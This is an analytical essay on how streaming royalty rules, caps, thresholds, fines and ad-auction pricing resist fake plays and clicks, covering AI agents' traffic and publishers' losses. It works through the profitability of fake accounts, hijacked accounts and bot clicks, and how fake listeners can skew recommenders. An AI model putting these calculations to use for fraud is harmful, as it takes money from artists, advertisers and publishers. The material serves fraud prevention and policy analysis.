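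The user-centric rule divides the $7 from each subscriber only among the artists that subscriber played. The uploader gets back the $7 from the fake account and loses $3. Extra plays make no difference, because the account generates the same $7 whether it makes 2,100 plays or 21,000.

The user-centric rule also removes the advantage of discounts if the service divides the fee each subscriber actually pays. The fake family-plan listener described earlier paid $2.67 a month and could collect $4.20 because the pro-rata rule averages everyone's fees. Under the user-centric rule, the same account would collect only $1.87, a loss of 80 cents.

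User-centric payment also changes what honest artists earn. A fan who plays 100 songs a month directs 7 cents to each play, while a fan who plays 2,000 directs 0.35 cents. France's national music centre (CNM) notes in *Music streaming* (2021) that the pro-rata rule boosts the income of tracks that heavy users play. Using data from Spotify and Deezer, the centre found that switching to user-centric payment would cut the top ten artists' royalties by 17.2% and bring generally small percentage gains to lower-ranked artists, according to Music In Africa's *Study reveals ‘limited impact’ with user-centric streaming payouts*.

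SoundCloud already pays some artists this way. MIDiA Research's *Changing streaming’s royalty model will unlock a new music economy* looked at 118,000 of them after almost a year. The number earning $100 to $1,000 had risen by 10.2%, and the number earning over $10,000 by 1.9%.

### What a fraud-proof rule has to guarantee

In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023) try to define what protects the user-centric rule. They favour it partly because it accounts for how many people play an artist as well as how often. They also propose that, under any payment rule, one subscriber who changes what they play should never change an artist's payment by more than one subscription fee. The band Vulfpeck inspired this test with *Sleepify*, an album of silent tracks that it asked fans to play while they slept. If such tracks last just over the 30 seconds needed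 to count as a play, a fan who sleeps eight hours can generate about 950 plays a night, worth about $114 a month at 0.4 cents a play.

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, set three conditions, each aimed at a different kind of manipulation:

- Under fraud-proofness, adding fake subscribers can't raise the combined pay of any group of artists by more than the fake subscribers' fees.
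- Bribery-proofness sets the same limit when someone persuades existing subscribers to change what they play.
- Sybil-proofness means that an artist who splits into several names, or several artists who merge, receive the same total as before.

The limits apply to groups of artists, so spreading fake plays across many artist names doesn't get around them. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that the rule treats all subscribers alike and all artists alike, because a service can't reliably tell which are fake. The rule must also pay nothing to artists with no plays, which excludes the trivial solution of giving every artist the same amount.

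They then checked three existing rules and a new one of their own. The equal-split rule divides each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists that subscriber played.

| Rule | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | No | No | Yes |
| User-centric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal split | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scaled user-centric (new) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any rule that divides each subscriber's fee separately passes the first two tests, since no account can bring in more than its own fee. The equal-split rule fails the third because an artist can easily release music under extra names. If a subscriber plays two artists, each gets $3.50 of the $7 fee. If one of them releases the same songs under three names and the subscriber plays all three, that artist gets three quarters of the fee, or $5.25.

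Ghosh and colleagues also argue that the pro-rata rule makes fraud hard to find. They define a group of artists' suspicious profit as the largest amount by which any set of subscribers could have raised the group's income beyond what those subscribers paid in fees. The uploader in the example has a suspicious profit of $39. Deciding whether any group of at most a given size has a suspicious profit above a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This worst-case result covers only play counts. A service can also use network addresses and payment details, so the result doesn't rule out useful detectors.

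Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof or bribery-proof rule can put a fixed limit on the ratio between artists' pay per play. In the example, the user-centric rule pays 7 cents for each play by a person and a third of a cent for each play by the fake account, a ratio of 21 to 1. An artist whose real fans listen all day also gets the low rate.

Their new rule, ScaledUserProp, is meant to reduce this gap. It credits every play at the same rate, but caps each account's total at its fee. If an account reaches the cap, the rule divides its fee among its plays. The service sets the rate so that the total still comes to $70. In the example the rate is 6.67 cents, so the nine people contribute $6.67 each and the fake account contributes $10. The uploader gets the fee back and loses only the cost of running the account, so this is a weaker deterrent than the user-centric rule's $3 loss.

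When the service passes on 70% of fees and nobody plays more than 1.43 times the average, ScaledUserProp pays exactly what the pro-rata rule pays. Above that limit, a fake account paying the full fee would profit under the pro-rata rule, so ScaledUserProp amounts to pro-rata payment with a ceiling at that point.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, covering 27 billion plays, and on simulated data for 10,000 users and 1,000 artists. They compared pay per play for the highest-paid and lowest-paid artists. ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay, especially when the service kept a substantial share of fees. On the real data, the equal split was furthest from equal pay. ScaledUserProp sharply reduced pay per play for the top 100 artists but raised it only gradually for the bottom 100. The tests measured fairness and did not simulate fraud.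 The protection against fraud rests on proofs that assume every account pays the same fee and the faker bears the cost.

### Whether fake plays dilute their own value

The proofs also set no limit on how many plays a fake account can make. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, objects that services remove large numbers of suspicious plays even without sophisticated detection. In Yu's model, artists can buy fake accounts, each of which gets a fixed number of plays past the service every month. All artists stay honest under the pro-rata rule as long as

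undetected plays per fake account ≤ average plays per user × (1 + premium ÷ (1 − smallest artist's share of plays))

The premium is the cost of a fake account minus the amount it adds to the artists' pool, divided by that amount. If an account costs $12 a month, including $2 of running costs, and adds $7 to the pool, the premium is 5/7, or about 0.71. The smallest artist's share is close to zero on a large service, so faking starts to pay when an account can play more than 1.71 times the average without being detected.

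Above that point, each new fake account adds $7 to the pool and takes out more. This lowers the value of a play until one more fake account earns only the $12 it costs, and faking stops growing. The table applies Yu's formulas to a large service where anyone can upload songs and buy fake accounts at these prices.

| Undetected plays per fake account | Fake share of all plays | Artists' income per real subscriber |
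|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the average | 0% | $7.00 |
| 2 times | 29% | $6.00 |
| 3 times | 64% | $4.00 |
| 5 times | 82% | $2.40 |

Yu is right that fake plays have a ceiling, and concludes that conditions assuming unlimited manipulation may be too strong. But a ceiling of 82% wouldn't reassure musicians who had lost two thirds of their income. Yu adds that fraud can make payments fairer by moving money from popular artists to the least popular, which raises the lowest income. In the model, though, every artist below a certain popularity cheats, and an unpopular musician who refused would lose the same proportion of royalties as a star.

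Both papers conclude that the user-centric rule makes buying fake accounts pointless and that pro-rata fails against unlimited fake plays. They differ over how much a service can rely on detection. Michael Smith's case supports Ghosh and colleagues. His accounts each played about 19,000 songs a month, some thirty times what an average Deezer user plays, and he collected royalties for years. Detectors have probably improved since, and may now catch accounts that play that much. But a humanlike agent could play three times the average, as many real enthusiasts do, and a service that discarded plays from all such accounts would penalise the enthusiasts' favourite artists.

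Yu proposes paying part of the pool by each rule. If fake accounts can play twice the average undetected, up to 71% of the pool can be paid pro-rata without making fraud profitable. If they can play five times the average, the limit falls to 18%.

### Caps on heavy listeners and minimums for songs

Deezer says its royalty calculation counts at most 1,000 plays a month from each user, and that the average user makes 600. RouteNote's *Deezer’s CEO reveals new dimension to royalty changes* reports that the chief executive who introduced the cap said 1,000 plays capture more than 90% of typical behaviour and anything above is "very prone to abuse".

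An account like one of Smith's would lose about 95% of its income under this cap, but a fake account that stops at the cap does better. If the average user's fee puts $7 into the pool, 1,000 plays earn $11.67, which covers a $10 subscription and leaves $1.67 for running costs. A cap of about 857 plays would remove that margin. Discounts make faking more profitable, and on the same family plan as before, an account at the 1,000-play cap would make $4.33 a month.

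Deezer also counts plays double for artists with more than 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 listeners. If nearly all other plays get this boost, an uploader with only 100 fake accounts would earn half as much per play, or about $5.83 per account at the cap, and lose money on full-price subscriptions. An uploader with 500 accounts would qualify for the boost. The rule also halves the relative pay of an honest musician with 400 listeners.

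The cap also affects devoted fans. Music Business Worldwide points out that 1,000 plays a month is only about 33 a day and asks whether the limit is too low. If a fan plays 2,000 songs in a month, each play counts for half. Complete Music Update (2025) warns that this could penalise artists whose superfans play them often.

Spotify instead sets a minimum for each song. Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that fakers can't aim for it. Tracks below the threshold earned about $0.02 a month on average and received about 0.5% of plays, according to Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024). Spotify argues that such small sums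 often didn't reach the artist, because distributors set minimum withdrawals and banks charge fees.

The threshold would hardly have affected Smith. His songs got about 400 plays each in one month of 2023, a rate of nearly 5,000 a year. The minimum number of listeners might stop someone with a dozen accounts, but Smith had over a thousand as early as 2017.

A threshold can even encourage faking. If a track earns nothing until it reaches 1,000 plays and each play pays 0.4 cents, the 1,000th play is worth $4 because it makes the other 999 count. Yu shows that if the threshold is slightly above the level fakers already reach, they buy more plays to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off. That result applies only to a narrow range of thresholds and leaves out the secret listener minimum.

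Musicians with many little-played songs lose the most under Spotify's 1,000-stream rule. Someone with 50 tracks at 900 plays each has 45,000 plays and earns nothing, while someone with all 45,000 on one track earns $180. RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks* reports critics' complaint that the rule marginalises niche genres with small but engaged audiences. Spotify replies that it redistributes all of the money to other tracks.

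### Fines for distributors

Caps and thresholds limit what fake plays earn, while a fine can make them cost money. Spotify charges labels and distributors for each track with a very high rate of fake plays, according to its *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*. The distributor TuneCore says the charge is €10 per track per month and passes it on to the uploader. A smaller distributor, Sepulchral Silence, says the charge applies when more than 90% of a track's plays are fake.

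Fines work especially well against thinly spread schemes, which thresholds and checks on individual songs tend to miss. A song with 400 fake plays a month earns about $1.60. If Spotify fined one such song in eight, the fines would cancel the income from the rest. Someone with 200,000 songs could owe €2 million in a month.

Apple instead charges a percentage of the royalties that the fake plays would have earned. In 2026 it doubled the range from 5–25% to 10–50%, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*. If an account grosses $95 on an $11 subscription, as Smith estimated, a service that only withholds royalties has to catch 88% of the account's plays to make faking lose money. Adding a 25% penalty lowers that to 71%, and a 50% penalty lowers it to 59%. Apple's *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation* puts manipulation at "well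 below 1%" of plays, but that figure, like Deezer's, leaves out fake plays the service failed to detect.

Innocent musicians sometimes pay these fines. EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* describes cases in which somebody added artists' tracks to playlists that bots play, without the artists' knowledge, and the artists were fined. A 90% cut-off exposes small artists most, because just over 900 fake plays can push a track with 100 genuine plays past it, while a track with a million genuine plays would need more than nine million. TuneCore also removes such tracks from every service and doesn't let the artist upload them again, which can harm the artist far more than a €10 fine.

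A fraudster can avoid a fine by abandoning the distributor account, leaving the distributor to pay. Distributors therefore have reason to find out who their customers are. In September 2026 IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, launched an initiative whose members promise to verify uploaders' identities, check music before release and share information about offenders. Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, lists 24 supporters but notes that TuneCore and DistroKid are not among them. DistroKid alone handles an estimated 30% to 40% of new music uploads, so a fraudster turned away by a member can still try a large distributor that hasn't joined.

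### Accounts that cost the faker nothing

Fraud-proofness is judged by comparing the faker's income with a subscription fee, so it offers no protection when someone else pays that fee, as with a hijacked account. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud*, an inquiry opened in October 2026 at the request of Congress, lists account hijacking alongside bot farms and click farms.

Suppose a thief takes over the account of someone who plays only 20 songs a month, on a service where the average user plays 600. The fee is $10, and $7 of it goes to artists. The table shows what the thief's songs earn.

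| Rule | Thief adds 20 plays | Thief adds 2,000 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $0.23 | $23.33 |
| Pro-rata with a cap of 1,000 plays | $0.23 | $11.55 |
| User-centric | $3.50 | $6.93 |
| Scaled user-centric | $0.23 | $9.90 |

The user-centric rule limits the total payout but pays far more for a few plays on a rarely used account, and no detector would notice so few. A thief with 10,000 stolen accounts of this kind could collect $35,000 a month from 20 plays on each. ScaledUserProp handles this case much better because a light listener's plays never earn more than the standard rate, but platforms need good login security under either rule.

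Bribes can be cheap too. Ghosh and colleagues assume that a briber pays a subscriber's whole fee, but someone who would keep the subscription anyway might let a program play certain songs overnight for $2 a month. Under the user-centric rule, the briber could collect nearly $7 and keep almost $5.

A free account has no fee to lose, so strict fraud-proofness would forbid it to add anything to an artist's income, and no service that pays for free listening can satisfy that rule. Ghosh and colleagues leave free tiers to later work. SoundCloud's *Fan-powered Royalties* says its payments depend partly on how many ads a fan has viewed, which ties a free listener's value to the money they bring in. If a fake listener hears 20 ads a day at a cent each, and artists get 70%, the account still earns its owner $4.20 a month at no cost. Advertisers bear that loss instead of other artists, and preventing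 it depends on the ad filters. Credentials that limit how many accounts each person can have would at least limit the number of fake listeners.

A real subscriber's own agent can also distort payments without any fraud. If it plays three-minute songs around the clock, it makes 14,400 plays a month. Under the pro-rata rule, those plays draw $168 from the pool at the rate in the table above. Under the user-centric rule, they can redirect only the subscriber's own $7. But if the subscriber personally listened to 300 songs that month, the artists of those songs get a total of 14 cents, and the artists the agent played get the other $6.86.

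Spotify defines an artificial stream as one that doesn't reflect "genuine user listening intent". That would probably allow an agent to put on music for someone who is working but exclude music played to an empty house, though Spotify would see the same plays in both cases. The company behind a popular agent would also have great influence over royalties. If its default playlist ran in a million homes, it could direct up to $7 million a month, and a label could buy a place on the list for much less than the price of a million subscriptions.

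### Fake clicks when prices depend on click rates

Advertising has no subscription fee to serve as a limit, but some auctions partly protect advertisers from rivals who use fake clicks to use up their budgets. In these auctions, the price of a click depends on how often people click the ad, so fake clicks also lower the price.

*Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) describes a standard auction in which the search engine scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that a viewer will click, then shows the ad with the highest score. For each click, the winner pays the runner-up's score divided by the winner's own estimated click rate. If the runner-up's score is 2 cents and the winner's estimated click rate is 2%, the winner pays $1 a click, so 1,000 views with 20 clicks cost $20. If a rival adds 20 fake clicks and the search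 engine raises its estimate to 4%, the price falls to 50 cents a click, and the 40 clicks still cost $20.

How fully the effects cancel depends on how the search engine estimates the click rate. Suppose it recalculates the rate once a day. On the day of the attack, the advertiser pays $1 for each of 40 clicks, which is $20 too much. The next day, 20 real clicks cost 50 cents each, which saves the advertiser only $10. In a 2005 paper, Immorlica, Jain, Mahdian and Talwar showed that estimates based on the number of views between clicks resist such attacks when there is one ad slot. In the simplest version, at each click the advertiser pays 2 cents for every view since the previous click. A thousand views then cost $20 however many of the clicks are fake.

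Fake clicks can still hurt an advertiser by making it win auctions at too high a price. An advertiser who bids $1.50 a click and has a true click rate of 2% values a view at 3 cents. If fake clicks raise the measured rate to 4%, the ad is ranked as if a view were worth 6 cents, so it can beat a competitor whose bid times click rate is 5 cents. The advertiser then pays 5 cents for each view worth 3. Gupta, Khirbat and Singh (2014), in *A Novel Method to Calculate Click Through Rate for Sponsored Search*, propose ranking ads by their share of all clicks, which reduces the effect of fake ones. If an ad with 20 of 100 clicks received 20 fake clicks, its share would rise from 20% to 33%, while its ordinary click rate would double.

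Dishonest publishers are harder to discourage this way. If an advertising network estimates one click rate across a thousand websites, one site's fake clicks barely change the price, and its owner collects almost the full amount for each one. To prevent this, the network would have to estimate a separate rate for every site, which is difficult for small sites with few clicks. The method doesn't protect ads sold by the view, since their price doesn't depend on clicks.

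### Paying for sales

An advertiser can also pay only when somebody buys something. *Hybrid Keyword Search Auctions* (2008) notes that paying per view, per click and per sale are equivalent when everyone knows the click and purchase rates precisely. If 1,000 views bring 20 clicks and one sale, then $20 per thousand views, $1 a click and $20 a sale all cost the advertiser $20. Bots break this equivalence, because 20 fake clicks cost the advertiser an extra $20 under payment per click but nothing under payment per sale.

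A publisher has to spend money to fake a sale. If a $100 purchase earns a $20 commission, the publisher loses $80 unless they can resell the product, return it or use a stolen card. The network can guard against returns and stolen cards by holding the commission until the return period and the deadline for disputing the card payment have passed.

This protection disappears when the outcome costs the customer nothing, and advertisers often pay for such outcomes, including sign-ups, app installations and requests for a quote. If a sign-up earns $5, an agent session costing between 1.2 and 13.5 cents can be profitable even when the advertiser rejects 97% of sign-ups. Advertisers can refuse to pay until the new customer spends something, but then they are paying for sales again.

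Payment per sale also moves risk to the publisher, who can't control whether the shop has a good product or a working checkout. The shop usually reports its own sales, and it saves money by reporting fewer. *Hybrid Keyword Search Auctions* proposes that advertisers submit both a per-view bid and a per-click bid, and that the auctioneer choose which to use. The per-view bid gives the auctioneer a hint about how often the advertiser expects people to click, but it doesn't solve the problem of fake views.

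Some buyers would have bought without the ad, and a dishonest publisher can claim credit for their purchases by faking a click just before they pay. A controlled experiment can measure the extra sales. The advertiser randomly splits people into a group that may see the ad and a group that can't, then compares their purchases. Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and the first makes 1,000 purchases while the second makes 900. The ad brought in about 100 extra sales, although the network's report might credit it with all 1,000. Fake clicks can't raise the estimate of extra sales, because bots that don't buy add nothing to either group's purchases.

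Experiments like this need many people to be precise. Because of chance, the true number of extra sales could be anywhere from about 15 to 185, so an advertiser who spent $10,000 would have paid between $54 and $667 per extra sale. Delegated agents can also make the measured difference too small. If a person is in the group that shouldn't see the ad but their cloud agent isn't, the ad can influence both groups. The experiment measures only the campaign as a whole, so it doesn't show which publishers to pay. To measure 50 publishers separately with the same precision, the advertiser would need ten million people.

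## Effects on advertising and publishing markets

Advertisers can respond to fake clicks by bidding less for every click, without having to detect the fake ones. Suppose a click by a possible customer is worth $1 to a shoe seller and one click in five is fake. If the seller bids 80 cents, 100 clicks cost $80 and bring 80 possible customers, so each customer's click still costs $1. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, called this "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Google's chief financial officer had said a year earlier that click fraud could threaten the company's business model. After Schmidt's remark, Google published a post titled *Let Click Fraud Happen? Um, No*.

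### When a search engine gains from fraud

Wilbur and Zhu (2009) worked out when Schmidt's argument holds in *Click Fraud*. In their model, two advertisers bid for one position beside the search results. The higher bidder gets it, pays the other's bid for each click and sets a budget. If the budget runs out, the lower bidder takes over the position and pays nothing, because nobody else is bidding.

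Suppose two advertisers compete for a search ad that 100 possible customers click each month, and each of these clicks is worth $1 to either advertiser. With no fraud, both bid $1 and the search engine earns $100. If they know that 20 fake clicks will come too, both bid about 83 cents, and the search engine still earns $100 from the 120 clicks. However, it may have to pass on more of that income to the websites that faked the clicks.

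Now suppose the advertisers know only that fake clicks average 20 a month. Four months in five have none and the other has 100, but nobody can predict which month that will be. The table shows the model's results for this case.

| Advertisers | Price per click | Winner's budget | Search engine's average monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know there will be 20 fake clicks | 83 cents | Covers every click | $100 |
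| Uncertain, and value a customer equally | 80 cents | Stops at 100 clicks | $80 |
| Uncertain, and the winner values a customer three times as much | 90 cents | Covers every click | $108 |

When the advertisers are alike, the winner stops at 100 clicks because in a bad month, when half of all clicks are fake, a further click would cost 80 cents and be worth only 50. A winner who makes $3 from each customer's click keeps buying, because even in a bad month a further click is worth $1.50. That winner pays the lower bidder's bid of 90 cents per click for an average of 120 clicks a month.

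Sellers competing for a generic term such as "running shoes" tend to be alike, whereas a company usually gains far more than anyone else from a search for its own brand. A search engine therefore loses money by tolerating fraud on generic terms but may profit from some fraud on brand names. Because advertisers can't see how hard a search engine tries to stop fraud, Wilbur and Zhu recommended that a neutral auditor check its fraud filters in confidence. They predicted that search advertising would survive as long as search engines caught and punished some of the fraud. They modeled one search engine with one ad position, so their results show what a search engine could gain but not that any has behaved this way.

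### Honest websites pay for dishonest ones

The discount also fails when some websites have more fake clicks than others. HUMAN Security reports that invalid click rates vary widely by advertiser, channel and mix of traffic.

Suppose an honest site and a dishonest site each supply 1,000 clicks. All of the honest site's clicks are real, but 40% of the dishonest site's are fake. An advertiser who values a customer's click at $1 and can't tell the sites apart will pay 80 cents for any click. Each site then earns $800, although the honest site's clicks are worth $1,000 and the dishonest site's are worth $600. The advertiser breaks even, so the honest site bears the whole cost of the fraud.

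If the honest site leaves, only the worse clicks remain and the price falls to 60 cents. If it stays, it has a reason to fake clicks too. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in 1970 for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough to persuade its owner to sell.

Wilbur and Zhu propose letting advertisers bid separately for each site, so that a site's fake clicks lower its own price. This works for large sites, but small sites supply too few clicks for anyone to estimate the right discount, as with site-by-site click rates. Advertisers can't easily find the average rate of fake clicks either, because, as an analyst told Fortune (2026), no company sees activity across the entire web.

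### Corrections that never reach the invoice

An advertiser can also lose money on fake views that somebody has already detected. In June 2026 STEP Network, which represents Danish publishers, sent labelled automated traffic to three of its own publishers' sites and bought the ads itself. STEP Network's *Is This the Death of Open Web Programmatic?* (2026) reports that all 3,114 views that cleared the auction were billed. The buying side paid 179 Danish kroner, the publisher's side received 145, and the companies in between kept the difference.

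Four weeks later, the publishers' ad server had removed 389 of the 19,962 test records it had logged, or 1.95%. The buying and selling platforms hadn't changed their figures, so nobody got a refund. The test used one buying route and a small volume. It also can't show how much the ad server filtered out immediately, because STEP took its first reading a day later. But it shows that a correction in one company's records can fail to reach the companies that send the bills.

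STEP also compared five ways of buying ads. When Google ran every step, corrections reached both sides automatically. In header bidding, where several independent exchanges compete for the same space, corrections had no route back, and the companies' counts commonly differed by 5% to 15%. STEP is developing its own billing system with Danish publishers, so it benefits from showing that the current one fails. But if its comparison is right, advertisers have a reason to move to Google even if Google's detectors are no better than anyone else's.

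### Salon's lost advertiser

Some buyers stop buying altogether instead of looking for the right discount. In late 2025 a mid-sized buyer ended all its spending on the online magazine Salon after Integral Ad Science sent it a report flagging invalid traffic, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*. Justin Wohl, who works for Salon on contract, blamed a surge of visits by AI agents and crawlers answering users' questions. He objected that plenty of Salon's readers were human and that the buyer could have withheld payment for only the flagged views.

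If Integral Ad Science's filter worked as the company told Digiday, the buyer was already not paying for declared agents, and it then gave up reaching the human readers as well.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for many independent websites, had looked for such traffic and not found enough to worry about. He called the problem "more fear right now than reality" but said other kinds of site might differ. His view fits the low counts of agents better than Wohl's does. But a publisher can lose a buyer over an alarm even if agents didn't cause it, and neither Integral Ad Science nor DoubleVerify separated agents from other bots in its reports at the time.

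### Shopping lists full of bots

By September 2026, some advertisers could quantify the problem. Digiday's *Marketers face dilemma around rising bot and AI web traffic* describes trouble with retargeting, in which a shop records who visited its site and pays to show them ads elsewhere. An AI agent that puts something in a basket or signs up for a newsletter looks like a promising customer, so the shop pays to advertise to it.

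The advertising agency GoFish said its online retail clients' bot traffic rose by an average of 80% in a year, and that the cost of winning a customer rose for a time. Clients then narrowed their lists, which raised the price of a thousand views by 20%. The higher price is worth paying if more than one-sixth of the removed audience was fake. For example, if views cost $2 per thousand and one-sixth are fake, a thousand human views cost $2.40.

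Other clients moved their money to social platforms or to retail media (ads that shops such as Walmart sell using their own customer data). Bots were one reason, but Megan Herling of the agency LERMA/ said that privacy changes and tracking opt-outs had also made retargeting much less useful. PPC Land (2026) adds that most of the unwanted traffic comes from crawlers and assistants doing legitimate work, so advertisers have nobody to bill for the waste.

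Some shops want more of these visitors. The pillow brand Mellow Sleep said traffic from AI assistants converted several times better than its average. At the British retailer John Lewis, searches by AI agents grew from 0.3% to 2.5% of visits in a year. A customer who arrives from an assistant has often already compared products, so a high conversion rate doesn't show that the assistant created the sale.

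### Where advertisers' money is going

National figures also show the move from open websites to large platforms. The *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) from IAB, the US trade body for online advertising, gives these US totals for 2025. The categories overlap because an advertiser can buy a social media ad through an automated system.

| Type of internet advertising | Revenue | Growth from 2024 |
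|---|---|---|
| All types | $294.6 billion | 13.9% |
| Social media | $117.7 billion | 32.6% |
| Search | About $114 billion | 11.0% |
| Display | $81.6 billion | 9.8% |
| Automated buying of all types | $162.4 billion | 20.5% |

IAB attributes the growth in display mainly to automated buying and to commerce media, which includes ads sold by retailers, so display revenue can grow while news sites lose income. The research company WARC found that traditional display advertising on the open web was declining worldwide, according to Communicate Online's *3 tech giants capture more than half of the world's advertising revenue*. Digiday reported that the forecaster Madison & Wall expected commerce media to grow 16% in 2026 and automated ad revenue tied to digital platforms and publishers to fall slightly.

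Fake engagement is only one possible cause of the growth in ad spending on platforms with logged-in users. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) attributes digital advertising's growth partly to better measurement and to the millions of small businesses that now buy ads. Platforms with logged-in users would attract this money even if every visitor to the open web were human.

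Advertisers are also moving towards paying for results. Advanced Television's *Creator advertising now a core media channel* (2026) quotes a comment on IAB's figures that investment was concentrating where companies could link spending directly to business results. This again favours large platforms, since a shop that also sells ads can see whether someone who viewed an ad bought the product, while a newspaper usually depends on the shop to report the sale. When Google tested payment per sale in 2007, it required advertisers to track their sales with Google's software.

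Subscriptions would avoid the problem, because a fake reader would have to pay. But PwC (2026) expects advertising's share of streaming video revenue to grow from 19.4% to 22.6% by 2030, partly because people in mature markets are tiring of subscriptions. News publishers are in a different market, but they need visitors before they can sell subscriptions, and AI answers are reducing their traffic.

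### Readers who never arrive

Google's AI Overviews answer questions at the top of its search results. In a randomised experiment cited by *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised searches that ended without a click by 33%. PPC Land reports other estimates of the fall in clicks, ranging from 34.5% to 61%. Links inside the answers replace few of the lost clicks. In a panel studied by *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

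A survey by the trade group Digital Content Next found that premium publishers' visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that AI Overviews caused a substantial relative fall in search traffic to English Wikipedia. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so ad fraud and advertisers' caution cannot explain the fall.

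Lost readers and fake engagement affect a publisher's accounts differently. Suppose a site starts with a million human ad views a month at $2 per thousand.

| What happens | Views counted | Price per thousand | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,000,000 | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| The site loses 14% of its readers | 860,000 | $2.00 | $1,720 |
| Bots add 250,000 views, and buyers know it | 1,250,000 | $1.60 | $2,000 |
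| Buyers wrongly assume that a fifth of the views are fake | 1,000,000 | $1.60 | $1,600 |

A drop in ad views at steady prices suggests that readers have left, while a drop in prices at steady traffic suggests that advertisers distrust the traffic. The advertising exchange Index Exchange found that 69% of publishers on its platform had fewer opportunities to show ads in 2025 than in 2024, with an average decline of 14%, according to PPC Land (2026). This looks more like lost readers, since bots add opportunities, but it could also reflect better bot filtering or fewer ads on each page. To separate these causes, publishers would need to compare prices and human visits at the same sites.

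### Charging AI for access

Publishers could also charge AI companies for reading their pages. These payments don't depend on human visitors, so bots don't undermine them. In March 2026 the trade group IAB Tech Lab published CoMP, a specification for how AI systems can agree terms with publishers and pay them. STEP Network said in September that, as far as it knew, no major AI company had publicly committed to using it.

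Some publishers make private deals with AI companies. People Inc., a large US magazine publisher, lets in bots from companies it has agreements with, such as OpenAI. By May 2026 it was blocking more than 30,000 user agents, the names that identify software requesting a page. A large publisher can refuse access until an AI company pays, but a small site has little bargaining power because the company can find most of what it offers elsewhere.

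Setting a price for AI access to a page is also difficult, because only the AI company knows how many answers it gave using the page. If a page shows three ads and the publisher earns 0.1 cents from each, each visit earns 0.3 cents. If an AI company fetches the page once and uses it to answer 100 people who would otherwise have visited, it would have to pay 30 cents to replace that income.

Delegated agents are a simpler case because each one reads for one person. An agent that loads 20 such pages would owe 6 cents, which is within the 1.2 to 13.5 cents that a short session costs in model calls. Its maker could afford that, but undeclared agents pay nothing, so a charge gives makers one more reason not to have their agents identify themselves. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots, told Digiday that regulation may have to make non-human visitors identify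 themselves.

Payment per page would also create a new kind of fraud, because websites could publish thousands of machine-written pages to attract paying crawlers. AI companies would then have to filter out these pages, much as advertisers now filter out fake visits.

### Growth in total ad spending

Total advertising spending has grown quickly, whereas it should have fallen if advertisers had stopped believing in engagement signals. WARC estimated that global advertising grew 8.9% in 2025, to $1.19 trillion (TechCentral.ie, *Tech giants take almost all additional advertising revenue*, 2025). For 2026, WPP Media and Madison & Wall both forecast growth of 11% (The Media Leader, *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market*, 2026), and WARC's October forecast was 11.9% (MediaPost, *Global Ad Composite Rises On WARC Upgrade*, 2026). WPP Media and WARC had both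 raised their forecasts since December 2025.

These figures are strong evidence against a general collapse, but much weaker evidence about the open web. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts Alphabet, Meta and Amazon's share of the market outside China at 57.6%. WARC expected their share to rise from 56.1% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. If that market grew 9%, the three companies' revenue would grow almost 13%, while the combined revenue of all other companies would grow about 4%, with some of them shrinking.

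Growth in advertising spending doesn't show that clicks are good evidence of human interest. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, advertisers who know what share of clicks is fake spend the same total whether that share is 5% or 50%, and when they are uncertain about the share, fraud can increase spending. Spending is also rising for other reasons, including Asian companies looking for customers abroad and AI companies' own advertising.

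Agents made up only 0.2% of visitors in November 2026 by Packer's count, so ad spending in 2025 and 2026 can't show how advertisers would react if agents made up a tenth of their audience. The price of open-web ads relative to the extra sales they produce would be a better guide, because it should fall as fake or inattentive views increase, even while total spending grows.

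## Effects on recommenders and on training data from the web

An advertiser pays for a fake click once, but the click may affect a model's output for months if the model is trained on it. Shops, streaming services and social networks train recommenders on clicks, plays and watch time. AI developers have used votes to choose which web pages to train on and which answers to train models to prefer, and they also pay people to write and judge examples. Any of these sources can contain false engagement. Language models also write a growing share of the web's text, which affects training differently from false engagement.

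### Recommenders that learn from clicks and plays

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. Suppose a streaming service is choosing a song for someone who plays an album. Of the album's 1,000 other listeners, 60 also play a jazz song and 40 play a folk song, so the service recommends the jazz song. If 21 fake listeners play both the album and the folk song, the service recommends the folk song instead. On a service with a million users, the fakes are only 0.002% of accounts, but they can change the recommendation because it depends on about a hundred people's choices.

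Large services usually train a model instead of counting pairs. The model represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until each user's list matches the lists of the items they chose. The weakness remains, because the numbers for an obscure item depend on the few people who have tried it.

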